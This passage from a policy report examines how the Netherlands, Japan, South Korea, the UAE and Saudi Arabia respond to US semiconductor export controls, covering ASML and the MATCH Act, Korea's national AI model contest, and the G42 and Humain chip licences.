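The Dutch government first tried quiet persuasion. On 23 June 2026 Sjoerdsma met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. It was the second time in a short period that Dutch ministers had gone to Washington over the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Sjoerdsma told reporters that the two countries agreed on keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but that "cooperation by force" was undesirable, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

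On the same visit, Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration, so the Netherlands was joining one American scheme while lobbying against another. Signing committed it to little, since the declaration does not restrict which machines it may sell. But a government that wanted to distance itself from Washington's technology policy in general could easily have declined to sign.

In September the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was still confident of a compromise (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten*, 2026). By November the government had hardened its tone, and the foreign ministry called the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch were focused on preventing the bill from passing.

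During Berendsen's trip, the Dutch and Chinese governments reaffirmed their talks on export controls. But their joint declaration did not mention the bill, according to Zhang in *The Epoch Times*, and Berendsen also complained about China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, so the trip may not have been a move towards China.

On 30 November the Dutch raised the matter at a meeting of EU trade ministers, where Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed them, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Commissioner Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". POLITICO reported that he privately urged ministers to tone down their criticism to avoid a backlash in Washington.

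Germany has a commercial stake because two of ASML's most important suppliers, the optics company Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the bill would put a disproportionate burden on European firms. France objects to the bill's extraterritorial reach. At an appearance with Jetten in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron called for solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, without naming the United States.

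Officials have stayed vague about retaliation. Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands and the EU would consider whether countermeasures were necessary, and the French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all EU instruments remained available but that Paris would not "react impulsively", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 4 December a reporter asked Jetten whether the cabinet would use ASML's position as leverage, since American chipmakers cannot do without its machines. Jetten declined to say but added that the country had to be prepared for everything, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

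European governments have defied an American order of this kind before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Western European governments told companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the comparison is weak, because those governments considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, while the MATCH Act threatens particular companies' income. The warning has also been much longer this time.

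ASML could also face penalties from Beijing. In April China adopted regulations that allow it to fine foreign companies, freeze their assets and restrict their trade if they help apply foreign laws that it considers improper. A company might therefore be punished in China for following American orders to stop servicing machines there, or in the United States for ignoring them.

### The complaint about Nvidia

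European politicians also accuse Washington of hypocrisy, because the Trump administration has let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," said Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*, 2026). Supporters of the bill could reply that chips wear out or become obsolete, while a machine keeps making chips for years. That is a reason to treat machines more strictly, but it does not explain why the Netherlands should give up sales in the name of security while Washington takes a share of Nvidia's sales.

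The complaint may soon weaken. Congress is moving a bill alongside the MATCH Act that would stop sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia says it has already stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it had permission to ship there. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

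### The defence bill

The sponsors have attached the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December they secured the last approval they needed to include it, from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland reports that negotiators expected to release the final package within days. The Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in mid-December and saw almost no chance of defeat as long as the bill stays in the package, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026).

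Negotiators softened the text on servicing. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, but would not face an outright ban. The April version also required a licence, but with an instruction to refuse applications, so the concession seems to be that Washington could now approve them.

Sjoerdsma rejected the compromise on 4 December. The Netherlands still wanted to stop the MATCH Act and would look at ways to resist its application if it passed, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. The cabinet sent a letter of protest to Congress. Jetten plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but that may be too late.

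The administration has offered little help. A senior European official told POLITICO that the White House had told Brussels that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it. Ricketts said no when asked whether the sponsors would soften the bill to protect European industry, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

### What ASML could lose

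China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion. The company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, which would still be around €9 billion if total sales reach the €44 billion to €45 billion it forecasts. IO+ cites a loss of up to $9 billion under the bill. That is close to ASML's entire business in China, so it is best read as an upper limit.

According to IO+, Dassen estimates that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. The revenue estimate seems too high if it covers servicing alone. ASML's service and upgrade business brought in 25.1% of its worldwide sales in 2025, so China would have to account for more than half of that business, although it bought less than a third of everything ASML sold. Elsewhere, IO+ puts the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, about 3% of sales. Dassen's estimate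 probably includes lost sales of new machines.

JPMorgan expects the act to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an analysis for German investors. It also reports that ASML does not expect to meet all customer demand in 2027 or 2028. Other buyers might therefore take some of the machines that Chinese companies could no longer order, though a spare DUV machine would not help a customer waiting for an EUV machine.

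### Why the Dutch resisted this time

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines cannot by itself explain the change in Dutch behaviour, because the company already had that monopoly in 2019, when The Hague gave way over a single licence, and still has it. The monopoly does help to explain why Washington negotiated in 2023, why it let the Dutch take back the licensing in 2024 and why even the MATCH Act starts with talks. But ASML also relies on American technology, and a Dutch threat to withhold machines from American customers would hurt ASML too. This may be why Jetten would neither make the threat nor rule it out.

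The value of the China trade explains the timing of Dutch resistance even less well. Chinese companies bought about 40% of ASML's equipment in 2024, the year the Dutch adopted the American restrictions on the 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch resisted the MATCH Act in 2026, when the share was about half as large. Lost sales still matter, because the act could end most of ASML's remaining sales to China, whereas the 2024 decision cost the company little, since Washington already controlled both models.

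The form of the US demand fits the Dutch record better. The Dutch accepted American controls when they could present them as their own decision, and objected when Washington imposed them, as it did in October 2023 and would do under the bill. They protested and signed Pax Silica on the same trip. They then turned down softer terms on servicing that would have saved ASML some money but left the decision to Washington.

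The Dutch also disagree with the content of the American controls. If they cared only about who issues the licences, they could adopt the controls themselves within the 150 days and keep running the licensing process, much as they did in 2024, but they have not offered to. In June Sjoerdsma told parliament that the government shared its partners' security concerns but wanted to judge each export application individually. Years of talks had also failed to persuade the government to restrict servicing.

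Between 2024 and 2026 the Netherlands also got a new government, and two years of tariff disputes strained its relations with Washington. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China, and that the United States appears accommodating towards Moscow. An ally that doubts US protection has less reason to give up trade for it. Bargaining has also become harder for the Dutch. Rutte could settle matters with Pompeo, and later ministers with the Biden administration, but Jetten faces a law that Congress wrote, and the president can offer him only lax enforcement.

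If the bill passes, the Dutch response on servicing will be the most informative. The government could write its own licensing rule for maintenance work in China and ask Washington to lift the American one, repeating the 2024 bargain. Or it could tell ASML to keep servicing the machines, as European governments told their companies to keep building the pipeline in 1982. No Dutch government has yet gone that far over chips.

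## Japan and South Korea: chips, export rules and national models

In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking machines and memory chips. It exempted Japanese and Dutch machines from some of the new requirements, but not South Korean ones. Japan and South Korea are similar allies in most other ways. Both host tens of thousands of American troops, have China and North Korea as neighbours, and have companies that chipmakers elsewhere could not easily replace. Japan is strongest in equipment and South Korea in memory. But Japan wrote its own export controls, while South Korea left its companies to deal with the American ones.

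### Controls that do not name China

The Biden administration reportedly reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment in January 2023. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, Washington needed the two allies to control machines that no American company makes, and to stop their firms from selling China equipment that American firms no longer could. In March, Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, including machines for etching, cleaning and lithography. The controls affected about ten Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron.

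Japan did not acknowledge any deal with the United States. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan's tighter controls on chip equipment exports were not coordinated with the United States, were not a ban and applied to all regions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. On paper, the Japanese rules are broader than the American ones because exporters need a licence for every destination.

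CSIS thinks Japan did not name China in its export rules to make retaliation less likely. Verdict reports that a Japanese official gave Reuters a legal reason, saying Japan cannot sanction a particular country unless it is directly involved in a conflict and "all you need to do is control the item". This reason is not fully convincing, because in July 2019 Japan took South Korea off its list of trusted trade partners and began to require individual licences for several chemicals that chipmakers use. Japanese officials can evidently treat one country more strictly than others, so fear of retaliation is probably the better explanation.

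The Chinese government saw the announcement as aimed at China. Days later, its foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once "brutally contained" Japan's own chip industry and that Japan should not "help a villain do evil".

Because Japan's export rules name no target country, its policy towards China depends on how officials at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) decide each application. According to CSIS, about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. Much of this may have been older equipment outside the controls, so the figure does not show that METI was lax, but it explains why members of the US Congress kept pressing Tokyo to do more.

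American pressure also shaped the export control system Japan used in 2023. In 1987 US intelligence discovered that the Toshiba Machine Company had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers, in breach of CoCom's rules. Under pressure from Washington and other allies, Japan rewrote much of its 1949 trade law and set up a centre to help companies comply with export controls.

### What Japan got for its controls

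Japan kept adding to its export control list. In September 2024 it added some electron microscopes and the technology for the newest type of transistor. It proposed 21 more items in January 2025, its third expansion in less than two years by Market Access Map's count, and the additions took effect in May. It was slower to restrict servicing. In 2024 Washington pressed Japan to limit Tokyo Electron's repairs of restricted machines already in China, and Beijing threatened to retaliate if Tokyo tightened its controls (Fortune, 2024). Tokyo Electron still had staff in Chinese factories in 2026.

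The December 2024 rule rewarded Japan for its earlier action on export controls. BIS claimed authority over many foreign chipmaking machines but excluded 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from some of the new licence requirements. According to *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article by the head of a Japanese compliance software company, BIS said it excluded them because their governments belonged to the international export control groups and had the power to control key machines themselves. Tokyo Electron may therefore need a licence only from METI to ship a covered machine from Japan to a Chinese factory, while a South Korean competitor shipping a similar machine may need one from Washington.

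South Korea came close to meeting the stated criteria. It belongs to the same international groups, and in August 2024 it amended its Foreign Trade Act, potentially allowing the government to control items that only a smaller set of countries had agreed to control. But it had not used that power, and American officials concluded that it lacked "equivalent controls". They left open the possibility of an exemption if Seoul adopted such controls later.

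Japan, which had followed Washington more closely, ended up with more say over its own exports than South Korea. The Dutch made a similar exchange in September 2024. These cases suggest that an ally can follow US controls closely and still keep some autonomy. An ally that writes American restrictions into its own law gives up some trade but can still decide individual cases, and Japan can do so without a presumption of denial. An ally that does not adopt the restrictions may lose the trade anyway, along with the power to decide those cases.

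Washington can also take the exemption away, and the House version of the MATCH Act lists this among the possible responses if allies do not match American controls. Japan's position on the bill is harder to establish than the Dutch one. Several Japanese toolmakers earn more than 30% of their revenue in China, according to Hamamoto, so they have much the same reasons as ASML to oppose the bill. In February 2025 Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba agreed with President Trump to keep discussing how to align export controls. But when Hamamoto checked METI's list of rule changes in October, it showed no new controls on chipmaking equipment for 2026, which suggests that Tokyo had not moved to satisfy Congress in advance.

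### Japanese chips with American partners

Japan is also spending heavily to make advanced chips again. Its main project is Rapidus, a Tokyo company that plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in fiscal year 2027. In April 2026 the government promised it another 631.5 billion yen, bringing state support since 2022 to as much as 2,454 billion yen (about $16 billion), according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). Private investors have been more cautious, with 32 companies putting in a total of 167.6 billion yen by late February, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026).

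In 2021 METI said it wanted Japan to be both "strategically essential and strategically independent". Japan's spending serves the first aim better than the second. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will depend less on TSMC in Taiwan but no less on the United States, since the American company IBM is a major partner of Rapidus. Japan will also give Micron, another American company, up to 500 billion yen towards a plant in Hiroshima that will make memory for AI, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Min. Akazawa Inspects Micron's Hiroshima Chip Plant* (2026). Seo (2026) reports that a very large part of the $550 billion Japan has agreed to invest in the United States will go to AI and chip manufacturing there.

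Japan's relations with China have become much worse. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of civilian goods with military uses that might strengthen Japan's armed forces, according to Mondaq's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls On Dual-Use Items To Japan*. In September it began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% from importers of a Japanese chipmaking chemical. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* links the pressure to the prime minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks in 2025 about a possible conflict over Taiwan. This pressure gives Japan good reason to stay close to Washington, however well Rapidus does.

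### Why AI chips need South Korean memory

South Korea's strongest position in AI is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data an AI chip is working on. AI chips can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. A language model typically has to read nearly all its parameters from memory to produce each word. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An ordinary memory module delivers about 50 gigabytes a second, so one reading would take about 1.4 seconds. Nvidia's H100 reads its HBM at more than 3,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs only about 0.02 seconds. In practice, chips use each reading to serve many users at once, but memory speed still limits how fast they can answer.

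HBM is fast because manufacturers stack thin memory chips, run thousands of tiny vertical connections through the silicon, and place the stack right beside the processor. Each stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary module. The stacks are difficult to make because one faulty layer can ruin the rest. If each of 12 layers had a 1% chance of a fault, about 11% of the stacks would fail.

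South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. The Korean companies therefore hold a chokepoint, but they share it with Micron, which is expanding with Japanese money.

The December 2024 US rule restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, even from factories in South Korea. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and finds a manufacturer still needs this memory, so the rule also affects chips that contain nothing from Nvidia. The rule took effect without any change in South Korean law.

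### Permission for factories in China

The Korean companies also make ordinary memory inside China. Samsung makes flash memory, the kind that stores files, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. These factories need American machines, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of such machines to China.

The Biden administration then gave both companies validated end-user status, which let their Chinese factories receive approved American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. In August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the status, effective 31 December. Shortly before the deadline, the administration instead approved shipments for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. From 2027 the companies have to apply every year, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

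The factories have stayed open under the new system, but Samsung and SK Hynix can no longer be sure several years ahead that they will get the machines they need, and Washington regularly has a chance to ask for something in return. Still, in August 2026 both companies were raising their spending on equipment for their Chinese flash plants through 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). They may want to install as much as possible while they can still get permission.

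SK Hynix has since found that planning a large investment in the United States does not guarantee permission to install American chipmaking machines in China. It was considering a $45 billion investment in New York and hoped to finance part of it by producing more in Dalian, China, which required new American machines. The Commerce Department was reluctant to approve them because they could expand or upgrade a Chinese site. The delay threatened the plan, which SK Hynix needed to settle before a tax incentive expired at the end of the year, according to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026).

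In the opinion piece *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that Washington is placing heavy burdens on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Chinese state media made the same complaint and urged Korean chipmakers to resist. Washington has a security reason for caution, since flash memory made in Dalian adds to the chips and skills available in China. But the dispute also shows that SK Hynix's chokepoint in HBM gives it little leverage elsewhere. Withholding HBM from Nvidia would mean giving up some of its most valuable sales, much as ASML would hurt itself by withholding machines from American customers.

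The November 2026 rule on remote computing also restricted a fast track that chip manufacturers had used to handle orders from designers in other countries. The fast track ran through approved packaging companies, which put finished chips into their casings. BIS narrowed it sharply to stop Chinese buyers from ordering advanced chips through shell companies, and the Korean industry fears that Samsung's contract chipmaking business will suffer, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

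### A competition to build a Korean model

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies and ministries could adapt to their own needs. The goal was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams entered, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and the government planned to eliminate some of them at each stage.

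In the first round, which ended in January 2026, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, an expert panel for 35 and user feedback for 25. LG led in all three. The government eliminated NC AI and Naver, a favourite. Naver had met the performance standard, but the rules required teams to train their models from scratch, and it had used ready-made components from the Chinese company Alibaba for processing images and sound. Yoo wonders in *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy* whether any useful AI system can be sovereign in that sense if Naver's could not.

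The startup Motif Technologies joined for the second round, and the government eliminated it in August. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), Motif objected because its model had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. The ministry defended how it weighted the tests against the other criteria. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry will choose two winners in February 2027.

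| Developer | Index score, August 2026 | Index score, 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Not listed |
| Upstage | 37 | 14 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 8 |
| KT (not in the contest) | – | 11 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 66 |

The Korean models' scores fell between the two dates because Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version, not because the models got worse. Only scores in the same column are comparable. In the December column, taken from ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, the best Korean model scored about a fifth of what the leader did.

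The government describes the gap very differently. ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026) reports that the government will launch free public AI services from SK Telecom, Kakao and KT on 15 December, and that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet the project had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. A service can perform better than its underlying model on everyday tasks, particularly when it connects to government systems. But the ministry has not said which foreign services it used for the comparison or how it measured them. Foreign models can't account for much of the result, because the rules limit them to a fifth of usage.

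LG's newer model, K-EXAONE 2.5, looks stronger. In LG's own tests, it slightly beat a lightweight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on three of four measures but lost to another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on three of four. South Korea has produced eight models that Epoch AI classes as notable, third after the United States with 43 and China with 30. The country has people who can train large models, but it does not have a frontier model.

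### Ten thousand more Nvidia chips

South Korean officials said AI competition had entered a new phase after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In October they announced a frontier AI project, separate from the existing national model project, to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. It is due to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, which participating companies will have to match (Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Critics asked why the country needed two programmes. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, said American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the first one began, and "what was lacking was our strategy" (Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

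Of the 4.7 trillion won, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the rest is for training data. More than four-fifths of the public money for South Korea's most ambitious attempt at AI independence will therefore go to a system built around American chips. The government eliminated Naver for using Chinese components in its model, but it has no comparable rule about hardware and could hardly have one, because no Korean chip can yet replace Nvidia's for training at this scale. Some of the money may come back to Korea, since Nvidia needs high-bandwidth memory from Korean suppliers.

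Like the new data centre in the earlier worked example, the project gives South Korea more to lose if Washington punishes the country, although ten thousand chips are a small part of the world's supply.

### Whether Seoul's policy changed

South Korea had done little to adopt American controls before the model contest began. In March 2025, CSIS noted that South Korea had still not restricted advanced chip technology beyond what the international groups had agreed on, although Japan and the Netherlands had done so two years earlier. The main legal change, the August 2024 amendment, also came before the contest, so the new models cannot have caused it.

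South Korea has not clearly turned in either direction since. Seoul has left its chipmakers to seek permission from Washington and has not told them to ignore American rules. Korean companies are trying to invest in New York and upgrade plants in China at the same time. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls South Korea a "technological swing state", a middle power with enough technology and room for manoeuvre to delay commitments and align selectively. The description fits, but South Korea was behaving this way long before it had a national model programme, when it stayed out of sanctions on Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. It also avoided taking sides over Huawei.

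Greater AI capability has tied South Korea more closely to American hardware, and the country has so far shown no visible independence in export policy. This is weak evidence of what a country with a strong national model might do, because the Korean models are too far behind to replace anything Washington could withhold and the contest is only 18 months old.

Japan and South Korea both rely on American troops to deter North Korea, which helps explain why neither wants to break with the United States. That threat explains much less about chip exports, since both countries face North Korean missiles but only Japan wrote its own controls. The threat may even make South Korea less willing to adopt controls, because Seoul wants China to use its influence in Pyongyang.

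China better explains the difference between Japan and South Korea. Japan worries about a war over Taiwan and has kept expanding its export controls despite Chinese threats. CSIS attributes South Korea's hesitation to its reliance on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation. In 2022 roughly 60% of South Korea's chip exports went to customers in China, though these included foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there. Japan's toolmakers depended on China almost as heavily, so trade alone doesn't explain the difference. South Korea is more exposed because its companies own large factories in China. Beijing can put pressure on those factories directly, and Washington can deny them machines.

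Seoul is much stricter with China when South Korean industry is at risk. Companies need government approval to export any of 76 protected technologies, and lawmakers strengthened the law behind this system in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees suspected of trying to steal trade secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker. If Chinese companies come close to matching Samsung and SK Hynix in high-bandwidth memory, South Korea may restrict exports of its memory equipment for commercial reasons, whether or not Washington asks.

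## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: large data centres on American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia plan to buy far more chips than the 10,000 from Nvidia that South Korea has. In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would have 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres and be the largest outside the United States. Saudi Arabia is aiming for 3 GW by 2030. Neither country has a defence treaty with the United States, although the UAE is a US Major Defense Partner, a status it shares only with India, and Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Neither makes advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so their domestic computing capacity can grow only as fast as Washington lets them import chips.

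Both countries were using Huawei's 5G equipment without apparent restrictions when Christie and colleagues scored them in October 2021, despite years of American military support. The prospect of getting American AI chips had more effect, at least on the Emirati company that most wanted them.

### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. It had worked with Huawei, and members of the US Congress feared American technology might reach China through it. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and a few months later its investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

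In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The agreement is a contract between the companies, though the American and Emirati governments helped to shape it. Microsoft says it requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and "know your customer" checks, which establish who is behind an account.

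American rules thus entered the Emirati AI industry through a contract, without an Emirati law. A contract is quicker to write than a statute and can be stricter, but this one does not bind other Emirati companies. Microsoft also had good reason to present it as a success, because its chip licences depended on meeting similar conditions. Its president, Brad Smith, said in November 2025 that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. By then the work had taken a year and a half and was apparently not finished.

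Washington licensed Microsoft first and G42 only later.

| Date | Recipient | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | The equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain, of Saudi Arabia | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
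| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, eight American companies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Advanced chips without a licence and with no stated limit, but only until 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42 |

G42's November 2025 allowance permitted much more computing power than Microsoft's, despite the smaller number, because the GB300 is several times as powerful as the older A100.

### How much is running

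Data centre plans are usually stated in megawatts (MW) and export licences in chips, but a recent Saudi order allows a rough conversion. Humain is buying about 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, for a 14 MW installation (EnterpriseAM, *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW*, 2026), or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At this rate, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 would need about 80 MW, and a full 5 GW campus would hold more than two million. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, CNAS, 2025) reports that the May 2025 deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. Filling the campus at that pace would take more than four years.

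Far less than the campus's planned 5 GW exists today. Khazna Data Centers, which is building the campus, had about 300 MW running in the UAE in August 2026 and almost 370 MW more under construction or in testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). On the campus, workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment inside. These buildings are the start of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The cluster's first 200 MW was due this year.

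The later phases may look very different. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began a war in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that the rest of the project would probably consist of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground, though G42 said work was progressing as planned. Iran's armed forces had named Stargate UAE as a possible target in April. Building for American companies may therefore have increased the UAE's need for American protection.

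### The conditions on the chips

The May 2025 agreement gives American companies much of the control over the campus. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and operate it "in partnership with several US companies". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, saying that American companies would operate the data centres and manage the cloud services, The National (2025) reported. Days later Lutnick wrote that Washington would authorise an advanced data centre abroad only if it worked with approved operators and cloud providers, such as Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

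In practice, Khazna employs more than 230 specialists to run its buildings, and its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, insists that nobody else should take responsibility for them. Emirati staff handle the site's power, cooling and security, while an American tenant runs the computers and decides who gets an account. Washington has also loosened Lutnick's condition by letting G42 and Core42 receive chips themselves.

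The same agreement reserves the campus's computing power for the big American cloud companies and other approved providers. Under the July 2026 rule, an exporter can ship chips without a licence only when the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved recipients (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, are on the list, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not. The state oil company, ADNOC, would therefore need separate approval to import advanced chips. Companies can apply to BIS to join the list, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

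The rule moved the UAE into the group of countries that get the most generous treatment under American export controls, giving its government and approved companies much of what a close ally gets. For chips, however, BIS still required a licence for every Emirati company it had not approved by name, so American officials kept the power to choose which companies benefited.

The public knows least about how Washington keeps track of the chips. The US Commerce Department announced the licences of November 2025 in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave no details. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies. Moving advanced chips to an unapproved company inside the UAE requires a licence, as exporting them does. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country who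 works with the Emirati authorities against smuggling networks.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that smuggling was easy to prevent because AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). An inspector can count server racks, but the scale of chip smuggling into China suggests that the hardware's size alone is a weak safeguard. Counting racks also cannot show who is using them remotely, so the customer checks matter as much as the inspections. The November 2026 rule on remote access reinforces those checks.

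Washington also expects investment in return. The UAE promised to build, invest in or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Emirati deals. The promise supports a wider Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Taken literally, it would oblige the UAE to match a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi by backing another 5 GW in America. Core42's own American sites are much smaller. It is expanding one in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis. Most of the matching capacity will therefore have to come from Emirati investment in other companies' projects, such as Stargate's American data centres. Saudi Arabia made a general promise to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to a separate White House *Fact Sheet* (2025).

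### Becoming an American company

Unlike the American companies on the list, G42 and Core42 have a deadline. In its explanation of the July rule, BIS says that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their status. The regulation itself says only that their authorisation expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how a company could satisfy it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling one.

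A sale would damage one of G42's main products, the "sovereign" computing it offers governments in the Middle East and Africa, which lets them use its data centres and keep legal control of their data. If G42 became an American company, it would have to hand over data to US authorities under the CLOUD Act. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the pitch. The CLOUD Act already weakens the pitch, because it applies to the American operators that run much of the Emirati AI infrastructure.

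The clause might be a way to keep options open, leverage in other negotiations, or a first step towards an American stake like the one the administration took in Intel. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring G42. Park thinks the vagueness will last as long as Washington sees commercial benefits and no evidence of risk.

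### Humain and the Saudi licence

Saudi Arabia started its national AI company, Humain, in May 2025. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns 51%, and the state oil company Aramco bought the other 49% in November 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Humain aims to have 1.7 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

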